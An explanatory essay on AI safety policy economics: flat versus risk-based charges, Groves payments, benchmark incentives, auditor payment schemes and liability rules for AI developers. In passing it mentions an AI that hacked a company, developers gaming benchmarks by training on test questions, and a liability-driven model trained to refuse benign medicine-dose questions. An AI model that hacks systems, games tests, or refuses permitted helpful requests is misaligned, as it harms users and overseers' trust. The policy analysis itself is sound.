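# Level and Marginal Incentives in AI Safety Policy

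## How an incentive can change a decision or leave it as it was

AI safety policy consists of the laws, charges, subsidies and company rules meant to make harm from artificial intelligence less likely. Much of it works through incentives. A court can make a developer pay for accidents, a regulator can require a licence or attach duties to large training runs, and a treasury can share the cost of safety research. Engineers do something similar when they add terms to the reward signal used to train a model. All of these change a payoff, but their effect on a decision depends on whether the payoff varies with what the decision-maker chooses.

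### Two bills for $50 million

Suppose a developer's new model has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident that would cost the developer $1 billion. Each percentage point of risk then costs it $10 million in expectation. Its engineers propose extra testing that would cost $11 million and cut the risk to 4%. The developer declines because it would spend $11 million to save an expected $10 million.

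Now suppose the government imposes a flat charge of $50 million. The testing still costs $11 million and saves $10 million, so the developer again declines to test. If the government instead charges $10 million per percentage point of risk, the developer still owes $50 million at 5% risk without testing. But because this charge falls with risk, testing now saves $10 million in charges as well as $10 million in expected losses. The total saving of $20 million exceeds the cost of testing, so the developer goes ahead.

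American banks have paid both kinds of bill. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails, charged every bank the same rate on its deposits for nearly sixty years. Garnett, Henry and colleagues (2020) explain in *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* that a bank could take on more risk under this system and leave other banks to bear the cost through their equal premiums. From 1993 the rate depended on a bank's capital and its supervisors' ratings, and ranged from 23 cents per $100 of deposits for the safest class to 31 cents for the riskiest. A bank with $10 billion in deposits therefore owed $23 million however safe it was, plus up to $8 million depending on its risk. The FDIC knew that this spread was too narrow to reflect differences in expected losses, but feared that steeper charges would hurt banks that were already weak. Most banks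 were already in the safest class, so becoming safer would not have lowered their rate.

The $23 million was a level effect on the bank's choice of risk. A level effect changes the total payoff by the same amount whatever the decision-maker chooses, so it does not change how the choices rank. The $8 million created a marginal incentive, which is the change in payoff from choosing a little more or less of something. Whether an effect is level or marginal depends on the decision being considered. The old uniform rate gave a bank no reason to be safer, but it made each additional $100 of deposits more expensive, so it was a marginal incentive on how much money the bank took in.

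The way an AI model is priced can also change one decision and leave another as it was. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, either for a fee per token (a small unit of text that the model processes) or for a flat subscription. A per-token fee raises the cost of each unit the firms produce, so they produce less. A subscription is a level incentive for the firms and doesn't change how much they produce. But it is a marginal incentive for the provider, which chooses how safe to make the model before bargaining over the fee. A safer model is worth more to the firms, and the provider captures more of that added value through a subscription than through a per-token fee, so it invests more in safety.

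Economists also distinguish between the intensive margin, which is how much or how carefully to do something already under way, such as how much to spend on testing a model, and the extensive margin, which is whether to enter, train, release or leave at all. Tax statisticians use a separate measure for each. The OECD's *Corporate effective tax rates*, which covers 105 jurisdictions, reports an effective average tax rate, which affects the choice between whole projects, and an effective marginal tax rate, which affects whether to expand an investment in a given place. For 2025, the mean effective average rate is 20.5% and the mean effective marginal rate is 20.0%, but the medians are further apart, at 22.2% and 16.6%. In four jurisdictions the marginal rate is negative, because generous write-offs and deductible interest make some investments viable that would not be viable without the tax.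 A company there can pay substantial tax overall and still have a tax reason to invest more.

### Where care stops

A developer that wants to maximise its payoff keeps spending on care as long as one more dollar reduces its expected loss by more than a dollar. It takes the cheap and effective precautions first, so each further dollar saves less than the one before, and it stops when the last dollar saves exactly one dollar. This is the first-order condition, and it also applies well outside AI. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) sets out a model of US metal mines in which a mine buys safety equipment until the fall in its accident costs equals the price of the equipment.

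In symbols, let *s* be safety spending, *p(s)* the probability of an accident, and *L* the loss the developer would bear if one happened. The developer chooses *s* to minimise

s + p(s)L

and, if it spends anything at all, stops where

−p′(s)L = 1.

Here −p′(s) is the fall in accident probability from spending one more dollar on precautions, and multiplying it by *L* gives the money saved. This is the standard model of accident law, which *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) surveys. Shavell assumes that *p* is falling and convex, which formalizes the point that cheap precautions come first. He treats the decision of how carefully to act separately from the decision of whether and how often to act.

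A flat charge *F* adds a constant to the developer's costs, which become s + p(s)L + F. The slope of a constant is zero, so *F* drops out of the condition and the developer chooses the same *s* as before. A charge of *t* times the accident probability changes the condition to −p′(s)(L + t) = 1, so the developer takes more care, just as it would if its own loss from an accident grew by *t*.

The 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* applies this reasoning to AI companies, which fund safety until another dollar spent on it earns no more than it would elsewhere. If outsiders do the kind of safety work the companies would have paid for, the companies can cut back, and the total amount of safety work may hardly change. An event that raises *L* has a different effect. The post argues that companies saw stronger commercial reasons to invest in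 safety after the "Hugging Face incident", in which an AI hacked a company.

### A developer in numbers

The example from the opening can now take a fuller form, which will serve for comparing policies. A developer spends *s* million dollars on safety, and the probability of an accident is

p(s) = 0.10 × e^(−s/50).

With no safety spending, the risk of an accident is 10%, and each additional $1 million removes about 2% of the remaining risk. An accident does $10 billion of harm. The developer bears $1 billion of this through lost business, repairs and the lawsuits it expects to lose. The other $9 billion is external harm, which falls on other people. Gross profit, before safety spending and expected accident losses, is $300 million.

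Left alone, the developer minimises s + 1,000p(s). The first-order condition is 2e^(−s/50) = 1, so s is 50 × ln 2, or $34.7 million, and the remaining risk is 5%. The expected loss is $50 million, which leaves a net payoff of 300 − 34.7 − 50 = $215.3 million.

The loss to society is $10 billion, so the best level of spending for society minimises s + 10,000p(s). This occurs when 20e^(−s/50) = 1, which gives spending of $149.8 million and a risk of 0.5%. Expected harm is again $50 million, and the net social value is 300 − 149.8 − 50 = $100.2 million. This calculation counts gross profit as the model's only benefit. Any fixed benefit to users would be another level effect, because it would raise the value of releasing the model without changing the best amount of care.

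The table lists these outcomes alongside the two charges. Net social value is gross profit minus safety spending and total expected harm. It leaves out the charges because they only move money from the developer to the government.

| Situation | Safety spending ($ million) | Accident risk | Developer's payoff ($ million) | Net social value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety spending | 0 | 10% | 200.0 | −700.0 |
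| Left alone | 34.7 | 5% | 215.3 | −234.7 |
| Flat charge of $50 million | 34.7 | 5% | 165.3 | −234.7 |
| Charge of $10 million per point of risk | 69.3 | 2.5% | 180.7 | −19.3 |
| Social optimum, no charge | 149.8 | 0.5% | 145.2 | 100.2 |

The developer has some reason of its own to be careful, because it gains $15.3 million by spending $34.7 million on safety rather than nothing. But it stops too early, at a point where another $1 million would cut the risk by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving the developer $1 million and society $10 million. Spending up to the social optimum would reduce the developer's payoff by $70.1 million, and nothing in its situation compensates it for that loss.

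These results depend heavily on the shape of the risk curve. Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) applies the first-order condition to a whole society and uses an exponential curve of the same family, but with a floor. In its baseline case, half the risk remains however much anyone spends. If the running example has the same floor, 5 of the 10 points of risk can't be removed. The developer's first dollar of care then saves only one dollar, so the developer spends nothing. The socially optimal spending on care would be $115.1 million, and even then the model would do $365 million more harm than good. Nobody knows how far spending can reduce the risk from advanced AI, so the example's figures are useful for comparing policies but not for estimating how much any real company should spend.

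### What a level effect can still do

Adding a constant to the developer's payoff, whether positive or negative, doesn't change the $34.7 million it spends as long as it stays in business. With a flat fee of $215 million, the developer is still $0.3 million better off than if it had stayed out, and its model carries the same 5% risk. A fee of $216 million makes the payoff negative, so the developer leaves and the risk from its model drops from 5% to zero. The higher fee violates the developer's participation constraint, the condition that taking part must pay at least as well as staying out.

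Level effects therefore act on the extensive margin, so a policy that "only shifts the baseline" can still have an effect. In this example, the $216 million fee does more good than the $50 million risk-based charge because it prevents a model with a net social value of −$234.7 million from appearing. That conclusion assumes that no other developer steps in with a similar model, and it depends heavily on how dangerous this particular model is. A flat fee drives out the least profitable developers, who may not be the riskiest.

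A grant can also change whether a developer releases a model. A developer with the same risks but a gross profit of only $60 million would not release one, since its safety spending and expected losses come to $84.7 million. An unconditional grant of $25 million for releasing a model would change that decision. The developer would be as careful as the first one, and its release would add $450 million of expected external harm.

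Three complications make this division of labour less clear. The first is the corner solution, where even the first dollar of care costs the developer more than it saves, so the developer spends nothing and a modest increase in its incentive doesn't change that. In the running example, the first dollar is worth spending only if the developer bears more than $500 million of the harm. Doubling its share from $200 million to $400 million doubles its marginal incentive but leaves its spending at zero. Corner solutions also appear in Tsoy's model, which leaves out catastrophic risks. There, a firm that buys access to an AI model adds only the safety work still missing after the provider's own effort, and adds none if the provider has done enough. Jones finds that the best level of public spending on AI risk is zero in some scenarios, mostly where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce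 it.

Cash also matters, because a firm that cannot borrow may pay a flat charge out of money it would have spent on safety. Suppose the developer has only $70 million to spend until its revenue arrives. A flat fee of $50 million leaves it $20 million for care, and the risk rises from 5% to 6.7%, although the fee has not changed what care is worth. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found this pattern in American workplaces. They studied a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and the oil price swings of the 2000s. Injury rates broadly fell in firms that gained cash and rose in firms that lost it, especially where debts were high. Cohn and Wardlaw acknowledge that none of these comparisons is a clean experiment, but the three shocks affected largely different firms and the results were consistent.

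The mining evidence helps to separate the effect of cash from the effect of the margin. When the price of a mine's own metal rises, the mine has more money for safety, but each hour of training or maintenance also costs it more in lost output. Charles and colleagues found that a 1% rise in that price led to 0.15% more injuries and illnesses per full-time worker. When the price rose instead for a metal produced by another mine with the same parent company, the first mine could gain cash through the parent while the value of its own output stayed the same, and its injury rate fell. Extra money therefore made mines safer, but when the value of their own output also rose, the effect of that rise was larger and injuries increased. An AI boom that gives a developer more cash may also make each week of delay for testing more expensive, so this evidence is a reason not to assume that a richer developer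 will be more careful.

Many policies affect both margins at once. The charge of $10 million per point of risk halves the first developer's risk, but it also lowers its payoff by $34.7 million. A developer with the same risks and a gross profit of $100 million would earn a net $15.3 million without the charge but lose money with it, so it would leave. A government that wanted the extra care without the exit could pair the charge with a flat rebate of $34.7 million. The rebate would restore each developer's original payoff and, because it is flat, leave the new incentive intact.

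### Marginal incentive and marginal risk

AI policy documents also use the word "marginal" in another sense, which is easy to confuse with its meaning in "marginal incentive". *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines marginal risk as the difference in risk relative to a baseline, rather than the total amount of risk. The baseline might be human performance, the models available in an earlier year, the company's previous model or, at several companies, a competitor's model. The idea became prominent in the debate over models whose weights anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework for judging how much risk such models add beyond that of existing technology, and found that there was too little research to tell.

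Later work has not settled how to measure marginal risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats marginal risk as minimal where a model only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and accessible, but notes that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that organisations do not share a baseline, so two companies can report different marginal risks for similar models.

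Marginal risk compares a world with the model to a world without it, while a marginal incentive compares two nearby choices by the same decision-maker. In the running example, the model's marginal risk is 5 percentage points if nothing like it exists, but only 1 point if existing models would have caused the other 4 anyway. Neither number measures what another $1 million of safety spending would achieve. If the marginal risk is 1 point and each further million removes about 2% of it, the next million averts $2 million of expected harm and is worth spending, even if the model adds little to the baseline risk. If spending cannot reduce the risk at all, no incentive to take care will make the model safer, even if its marginal risk is very high. An incentive can then affect only the decision whether to release it.

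## What mechanism design says about payments that do not depend on conduct

A charge of $10 million per point of accident risk works only if the government knows how risky each model is. The developer usually knows more about this than any regulator, and the charge gives it a reason to report a low figure. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules that work even when people have private information and act in their own interest. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a background paper for that year's economics prize, describes a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a predetermined rule turns them into an outcome. In an auction, for example, the messages are bids and the outcome is who gets the object and at what price.

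The designer faces two constraints. The incentive constraint requires that the act the designer wants pays the participant at least as well as any alternative act. The other is the participation constraint, which drove the developer out of the market when the flat fee reached $216 million. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, sets them side by side for an agent who chooses effort *e* at a cost *c(e)* and receives pay *s*, which is worth *u(s)* to the agent:

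E[u(s) − c(e) | e] ≥ E[u(s) − c(e′) | e′] for every other effort e′

E[u(s) − c(e) | e] ≥ U

E is the expected value, and U is what the agent could get elsewhere. The agent's payoff appears on both sides of the first line, so a constant added to it cancels. In the second line, the payoff appears only on the left, so the same constant can determine whether the agent accepts. For a sum of money, the cancellation is exact if an extra dollar is worth the same to the agent however rich it is.

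### The Groves payment

Suppose an AI lab must either release a model early or wait, and only the lab knows what early release is worth to it. In the early 1970s the economists Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found a payment that makes honesty the lab's best policy. Each party reports how much it values each outcome, and the rule selects the outcome *d* with the highest total. Party *i* then receives

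tᵢ = Σ vⱼ(d) + hᵢ

where the sum adds up the values that all the *other* parties report for that outcome, and hᵢ is any term that *i*'s own report cannot affect. If the others lose from the outcome, the sum is negative and *i* pays. As *Incentive-based Decentralization* puts the principle, each person pays the cost that their choice puts on everyone else, or receives the benefit.

It takes two lines to prove that hᵢ never changes the best report. Let d(r) be the outcome when *i* reports *r*, and let W(d) be *i*'s true value for an outcome plus the others' reported values. Then:

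payoff from reporting r = vᵢ(d(r)) + Σ vⱼ(d(r)) + hᵢ = W(d(r)) + hᵢ

gain from reporting r instead of r′ = W(d(r)) − W(d(r′))

The second line does not contain hᵢ. An honest report is best because the rule then selects the outcome that makes W as large as possible. (A constant added to every reward in AI training can drop out by a similar subtraction.)

Suppose early release is worth 60 to the lab and costs other people 40, while waiting is worth nothing to anyone. With h at zero, the lab pays 40 if it releases. That leaves it with a net gain of 20, so it releases. If release were worth only 30 to the lab, releasing would leave it 10 worse off, so it would wait. Both decisions are right for society, and the regulator does not need to know the lab's gain beforehand. A lab with a gain of 30 could claim 60 and get its release, but it would still owe 40 and lose 10.

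A flat charge of 100 changes neither lab's decision. The lab with a gain of 60 still releases, because it would lose 80 by releasing and 100 by waiting. The lab with a gain of 30 still waits, because it would lose 110 by releasing and 100 by waiting. But both labs now lose by taking part, so each will stay out if it can do so and earn zero. The first lab would accept a flat charge of up to 20, while any flat charge would drive out the second.

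In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) considers a conglomerate whose head office allocates resources based on reports from its divisions. Each division keeps its own profit and receives the expected profits of the others, minus a constant. Groves interprets the constant as a fixed charge or "franchise" price. The head office can set this charge at any level without making the divisions' reports less honest, and does not need to know how accurate those reports are.

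The converse also holds under fairly general conditions. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, proved that if the parties' possible values cover a continuous enough range, only Groves rules always select the efficient outcome and make honesty best whatever the others report. In the example, a regulator who knew that the lab's gain was either 30 or 60 could set the charge for releasing anywhere between those numbers and get the right decision in either case. If the gain could be any number, only a charge of 40 would be right every time. The regulator could then choose only the flat part of the payment, and could use it only to divide the money and keep the parties participating.

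Compensating the people who stand to lose 40 is difficult because they also have private information. If the lab pays them whatever harm they report, they should report 59. The lab, which gains 60, would still release, and they would collect 59 for a loss of 40. The Groves formula avoids this by paying them the lab's reported gain of 60, but the lab pays in only 40, so somebody else has to provide the other 20. Groves payments generally do not add up to zero. People also do not always find the best report, and in the few laboratory experiments on these payments, participants generally did not report truthfully.

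Economists later found a rule that balances the budget by requiring only that honesty be each participant's best choice on average, but some participants would rather not take part. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences therefore notes that the rule is feasible only where participation is compulsory. If everyone must agree before a shared project starts, the chance of funding it tends to zero as the number of participants grows. The Academy suggests that this partly explains why English villages decided to drain marshes and enclose fields much earlier than French villages, which required unanimity. AI companies that tried to fund a shared safety project by unanimous consent would have the same problem.

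Private information can prevent a deal even between two people. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) works through the sale of a piano when the buyer and the seller each know only their own valuation, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Under the best voluntary rule, they trade only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25, so they lose all the smaller gains from trade.

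### Effort that nobody sees

Groves payments deal with hidden information, but safety also depends on hidden action, such as how hard a team looks for flaws when nobody outside can watch. Holmström shows that a fixed payment is the best contract only when the principal, the party who pays, is content with low effort. To get high effort, pay must vary with some signal of it. For a choice between high and low effort, the best contract satisfies

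1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)]

where *x* is the result that the principal observes, u′ is the value to the agent of one more dollar, and f_H and f_L give the likelihood of that result under high and low effort. The weight λ comes from the participation constraint and μ from the incentive constraint. If μ were zero, pay would be the same for every result. With a positive μ, the agent earns more after results that are likelier under high effort and less after results that are likelier under low effort, and the adjustment grows with the strength of the evidence.

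Holmström illustrates this with burglary insurance. Suppose a householder can make a break-in less likely but cannot affect how much a burglar takes. The best policy then has a fixed deductible and covers the rest of the loss, because the size of the loss contains no further information about the householder's precautions.

Limited liability restricts how far pay can vary. Suppose a developer hires a firm to test a model. A cursory check costs the firm nothing, while careful testing costs it $1 million and cuts the chance that a serious flaw surfaces after release from 20% to 10%. The firm will test carefully only if it ends up at least $10 million worse off when a flaw surfaces than when none does, because the $1 million it spends reduces the chance of that loss by only 10 percentage points. If the firm could pay any penalty, the developer could offer it $2 million if no flaw surfaces and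 charge it $8 million if one does. The firm would expect to receive 0.9 × $2 million − 0.1 × $8 million = $1 million, which just covers its costs.

If the firm owns only $2 million, it can lose no more than that, so the developer has to pay it $8 million for a clean record to keep the gap between the two results at $10 million. The firm's incentive to be careful is the same, but its expected pay rises to $7 million, and the developer pays $6 million more in either case. A developer unwilling to pay that would have to accept a smaller gap and a cursory check. Courts face the same limit when damages exceed what a developer owns.

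### When only some safety work can be measured

Even where pay can vary freely, tying it more closely to the signal may do harm. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. One example is paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics expected to draw effort away from curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In the model, the agent's pay is αx + β, where *x* is measured performance. The rate α affects how the agent divides attention among tasks, while the fixed part β only splits the gains between the principal and the agent.

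Suppose the principal can measure task 1 but not task 2, and the agent does not mind risk. If the agent does some of both tasks, the best rate is

α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the marginal values to the principal of work on tasks 1 and 2. C₁₂ is the rate at which work on task 1 raises the agent's marginal cost of task 2, and C₂₂ is the rate at which work on task 2 raises that same marginal cost. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of task 2 that the agent drops for each unit it adds to task 1.

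Suppose a developer has 80 safety engineers. Forty work on problems covered by a public safety benchmark (a standard set of test questions), and the other 40 look for failures that no benchmark covers. When the government starts to pay for higher scores, the developer hires 20 more engineers and puts 80 of the 100 on the benchmark, leaving 20 on everything else. For every two engineers it adds to measured work, it removes one from unmeasured work. If an engineer prevents the same amount of harm in either job, the gain of 40 outweighs the loss of 20, but the best payment rate is only half the value of the measured work. If unmeasured work prevents three times as much harm per engineer, the loss is equivalent to 60, so the public is worse off even though the score rises. The formula then gives a negative rate, so the government should not reward the score at all.

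The result reverses if the two kinds of work help each other, for example if tools built for the benchmark also make other failures easier to find. C₁₂ is then negative, and the government should pay more for the score than the measured work alone is worth. So the case against benchmark bonuses depends on how much the two kinds of work compete for the same staff, which would have to be measured at real companies.

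Holmström and Milgrom also prove that if the unmeasured task is vital and the agent can shift attention freely between tasks, the best contract is a fixed wage, even for an agent who does not mind risk. Any reward for the measured task would draw all of the agent's attention to it. The proof assumes that the agent will do some work without a reward and does not care how that work is divided, so under a fixed wage it is willing to follow instructions. A developer that keeps a safety team for its own reasons might fit this assumption, and a flat grant with an agreed division of work could then do better than a bonus for scores. The developer in the running example does not fit it. That developer buys only the safety that pays for itself, so a flat grant would not change how much it buys.

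There is some evidence that people respond to pay in this way. Holmström and Milgrom cite a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test to improve a performance rating. A developer could do something similar by training its model on a benchmark's questions. They also cite fast-food chains, where managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profits, while franchisees kept at least 90% of sales. They argue that franchisees have a reason to look after the restaurant's long-term value because they own it, whereas a manager on commission might neglect it. The pattern fits the theory but doesn't rule out other explanations.

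Holmström and Milgrom's model also suggests a remedy, which is to give easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A government could fund benchmark work and open-ended searches for failures through separate organisations, so that a reward for the first could not draw staff away from the second.

### Paying auditors of AI companies

Independent auditors could look for problems that benchmarks miss, but they need a reason to look hard. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models a government that wants good audits of AI companies but cannot tell good auditors from poor ones. In the main example, a good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and a poor auditor never does. A good auditor loses 1 unit of money on each company it audits, while a poor one breaks even.

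The companies race to bring a new AI capability to market. Skipping safety work makes a company 1.5 times as fast but exposes it to a 60% risk of a disaster that destroys its winnings. If an auditor catches a company skipping safety work, the company has to slow to half the speed of a safe one. A company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when it sees that its auditor is good.

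If the government pays every auditor the same amount per company, poor auditors stay 1 unit ahead of good ones, so auditors' incentives do not change. Bova and colleagues compare two alternatives. The "adversarial" scheme pays a bounty for each unsafe company that an auditor catches. The "vigilant" scheme pays every auditor but takes the money back from any that missed an unsafe company. The table applies their formulas to a payment of 1.2 units.

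| How companies behave | Bounty: good auditor | Bounty: poor auditor | Vigilant: good auditor | Vigilant: poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good auditor | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The bottom row is important because it shows the case where good auditing changes what companies do. A good auditor on a bounty deters the companies it audits, so it catches nobody and earns nothing from the tools it paid for. A bigger bounty would not help. Under the vigilant scheme, the good auditor keeps its payment and the poor one loses it.

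Bova and colleagues find that good auditing pays in this situation if

g > (r_l − r_h)/(1 − p_l²)

where *g* is the vigilant payment, r_l and r_h are the profits of poor and good auditors without it, and p_l is the chance that a poor auditor catches an unsafe company. With their numbers, *g* must exceed 1. If poor auditors caught half of the unsafe companies, it would have to exceed 1.33, and the payment of 1.2 would be too small. The equivalent condition for a bounty is r_h > r_l + g × p_l, which cannot hold as long as good auditing is less profitable.

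The paper simulates 50 auditors and 50 companies that learn by imitation. Occasionally one tries a new strategy at random, and the more a strategy earns, the more likely others are to copy it. Under bounties, good auditors make companies behave safely, then run out of unsafe companies to catch and stop investing. The companies return to unsafe work, and both groups rarely leave that state. Under the vigilant scheme, good auditors and companies that respond to them become much more common. But some companies drift into always being safe, which earns them just as much while auditors are good. When companies are always safe, the vigilant payment is the same for every auditor (top row of the table), so poor auditors do better again. Auditing then gets worse, and unsafe work can return.

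Combining the schemes does not help. Good auditing survives when bounties make up 10% of the incentive but collapses at 20%. Very large vigilant payments keep auditors investing even where audits deter nobody. Bova and colleagues count the resulting delays as overregulation where the risk is low enough that society would prefer faster development.

These results come from a model without field data, and nobody knows the real detection rates. The model assumes that companies can see how good an auditor is but the government cannot, and that the government always finds out when an auditor has missed something. The results depend heavily on the last assumption. If the government discovered only a quarter of the missed cases, a poor auditor would keep three-quarters of its payment on average, and *g* would have to exceed 4 instead of 1. Successful auditing would also leave few incidents from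 which to judge auditors.

The model also leaves out regulatory capture, in which companies reward auditors for approving their systems. Bova and colleagues suggest fining negligent auditors, which removes most low-quality auditors in their simulations, but they warn that good auditors might also leave the market if they faced a high risk of fines for honest mistakes. When they reduce the number of AI companies from 50 to 10, the companies' behaviour becomes more erratic and the vigilant scheme reduces risk less. That is a serious limitation for the most capable models, which only a few companies build.

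## Liability: how carefully a developer works and how much it releases

Tort law, which covers most accidental injuries, lets a court wait until an accident happens and then make the developer pay for the harm. A developer with a more dangerous model expects to pay damages more often, so liability acts like a regulator's charge on accident risk, except that nobody has to measure the risk beforehand.

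Courts use two main liability rules. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires, which lawyers call due care. American courts apply negligence to most accidents between strangers. They keep strict liability for certain "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas or keeping wild animals. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that courts hesitate to add to the list.

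### Both rules can produce the right amount of care

Suppose courts make the developer in the running example pay for the whole $10 billion of harm from an accident, and it has the money. Its loss from an accident then equals society's, so it raises its safety spending from $34.7 million to the social optimum of $149.8 million, where the risk is 0.5%. Its profit is $100.2 million after $50 million of expected accident losses.

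Now suppose the rule is negligence, and the court sets due care at $149.8 million of spending. A developer that meets the standard owes nothing for the $9 billion of external harm. It still bears its own $1 billion loss, which costs it $5 million in expectation, so its total expected cost is $154.8 million. If it spends less, it must also pay for the external harm, and its lowest possible total expected cost is just under $199.8 million. So it takes due care and earns $145.2 million.

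Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, proves the general result. To keep the algebra short, let all the harm *H* fall on other people, and let s* be the spending that minimises s + p(s)H. Under strict liability the developer pays exactly s + p(s)H, so it chooses s*. Under negligence, spending more than s* gains it nothing. If it spends less, its cost is

s + p(s)H ≥ s* + p(s*)H > s*

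so s* is again the cheapest choice.

Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm, while under negligence it also has to work out how much care was worth taking and how much the developer took. Shavell points out that courts leave some kinds of care, such as how often a driver checks the mirror, out of the negligence standard because they cannot observe them. An AI developer may likewise take care over documented tests but neglect how attentively its engineers work, which a court can hardly reconstruct.

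### Only strict liability limits how much the developer does

The difference between the rules grows when the developer also chooses how many models to release. Shavell introduced this distinction between care and activity level in 1980. Let *n* be the number of releases and B(n) their total benefit to the developer. Society wants to maximise

B(n) − n[s + p(s)H].

The best level of care is still s*, whatever *n* is. The best number of releases satisfies

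B′(n) = s* + p(s*)H,

which means that the last release has to earn enough to cover both its safety spending and the harm it is still expected to do. A strictly liable developer faces the same sum and makes the same choice. A developer under negligence takes due care, owes nothing for the remaining harm, and keeps releasing models until B′(n) = s*. It therefore releases too many.

Suppose the developer could release four models with the same risks as the one in the running example but different gross profits.

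| Gross profit ($ million) | Developer's payoff under negligence ($ million) | Developer's payoff under strict liability ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 145.2 | 100.2 |
| 220 | 65.2 | 20.2 |
| 170 | 15.2 | −29.8 |
| 120 | −34.8 | −79.8 |

The developer releases three models under negligence and two under strict liability. The third model earns the developer $15.2 million only because other people bear $45 million of expected harm. If gross profit is the only benefit, the right-hand column also shows each model's value to society, so releasing the third model is a net loss to society.

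How much this matters depends on the risk that remains after due care. Shavell suspects that risk is small for most everyday activities, such as mowing a lawn. Blasting is dangerous even when everyone is careful, so the number of explosions matters a great deal. People disagree about whether advanced AI is more like blasting or mowing a lawn.

### Can a court treat release as negligence?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who helped design an AI liability bill in Rhode Island, argues that negligence is too narrow for AI. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) gives the example of an SUV driver who hits a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but generally not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects judges to treat AI companies similarly, asking whether they used established safety techniques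 but not whether they should have built the system at all.

Weil extends the argument in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, quotes at length and disagrees with. Weil adds the premise that some AI failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". If no known precaution would have stopped the failure, a plaintiff cannot name one that the developer should have taken. Weil concludes that developers cannot be held liable for these failures under negligence, and that strict liability is needed to make them take the remaining risk into account.

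Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), accepts that such failures may happen but argues that negligence law can still apply to the developer. Releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a cricket ball that hit a passer-by, Lord Reid wrote that if a ground is too dangerous for cricket, people should not play there at all.

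Ramakrishnan concedes that judges sometimes refuse to let a jury consider whether an activity was worth doing. They defer to social norms, under which the ordinary risks of driving are acceptable. But no such norm makes it acceptable for a company to release a dangerous system because it could not work out how to make it safe. A jury would also hear a broad instruction about what a reasonably careful person would do, with no mention of the economist's distinction between care and activity.

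He adds that he found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have argued instead that they took reasonable precautions. This is weak evidence against Weil, because the suits so far mostly concern chatbots and vulnerable users, where known precautions exist and give developers a stronger defence.

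A developer's incentive to release a model depends on how likely it thinks a court is to treat the release as a breach. For the third model in the table, which earns $15.2 million under negligence, such a ruling would add $45 million of expected damages, so a 34% chance of it is enough to stop the release. If courts got every case right, they would find a breach for exactly those models that do more harm than good, and negligence would control the number of releases as effectively as strict liability does.

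Shavell anticipated this possibility, noting that a person can be negligent merely for doing something, such as driving down an icy mountain road for little reason. But he limits the point to activities that are very dangerous and obviously of little use, because courts usually cannot tell what an activity is worth. A frontier model's benefits are seldom obviously small. Ramakrishnan replies that courts already weigh hard questions of this kind, as the drug case illustrates. But a drug has a short list of uses and usually comes with trial data, while a general-purpose model has thousands of uses and no comparable data. Weil's prediction about how courts will behave therefore seems safer, though Ramakrishnan is right that the law does not require them to behave that way.

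### Benefits that the developer cannot charge for

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model does to others but does not pay it for all the good. Suppose the third model in the table also brings $60 million of benefits to people who pay nothing for them. Its value to society is now $30.2 million, but a strictly liable developer still expects to lose $29.8 million, so it does not release the model.

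Weil thinks fears for innovation are exaggerated, because if AI is as promising as its supporters believe, companies will still want to invest even if they have to pay for the harm. That is true of the two most profitable models in the table, but not of the third. Weil and Shavell have both suggested elsewhere that the government should keep strict liability and subsidise activities with wide benefits. A $60 million grant would make the third model worth releasing again.

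But a grant for releasing a model pays the same amount however the model behaves after release, so it doesn't change the developer's marginal incentives over that behavior. Suppose that answering questions about safe doses of a common medicine earns the developer $1 million, gives users another $5 million of benefit for free, and leads to $2 million of harm. A strictly liable developer would train the model to refuse these questions, with or without the grant. Only a subsidy tied to the answers would change that decision. Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature will write such precise subsidies, or that an agency could run them.

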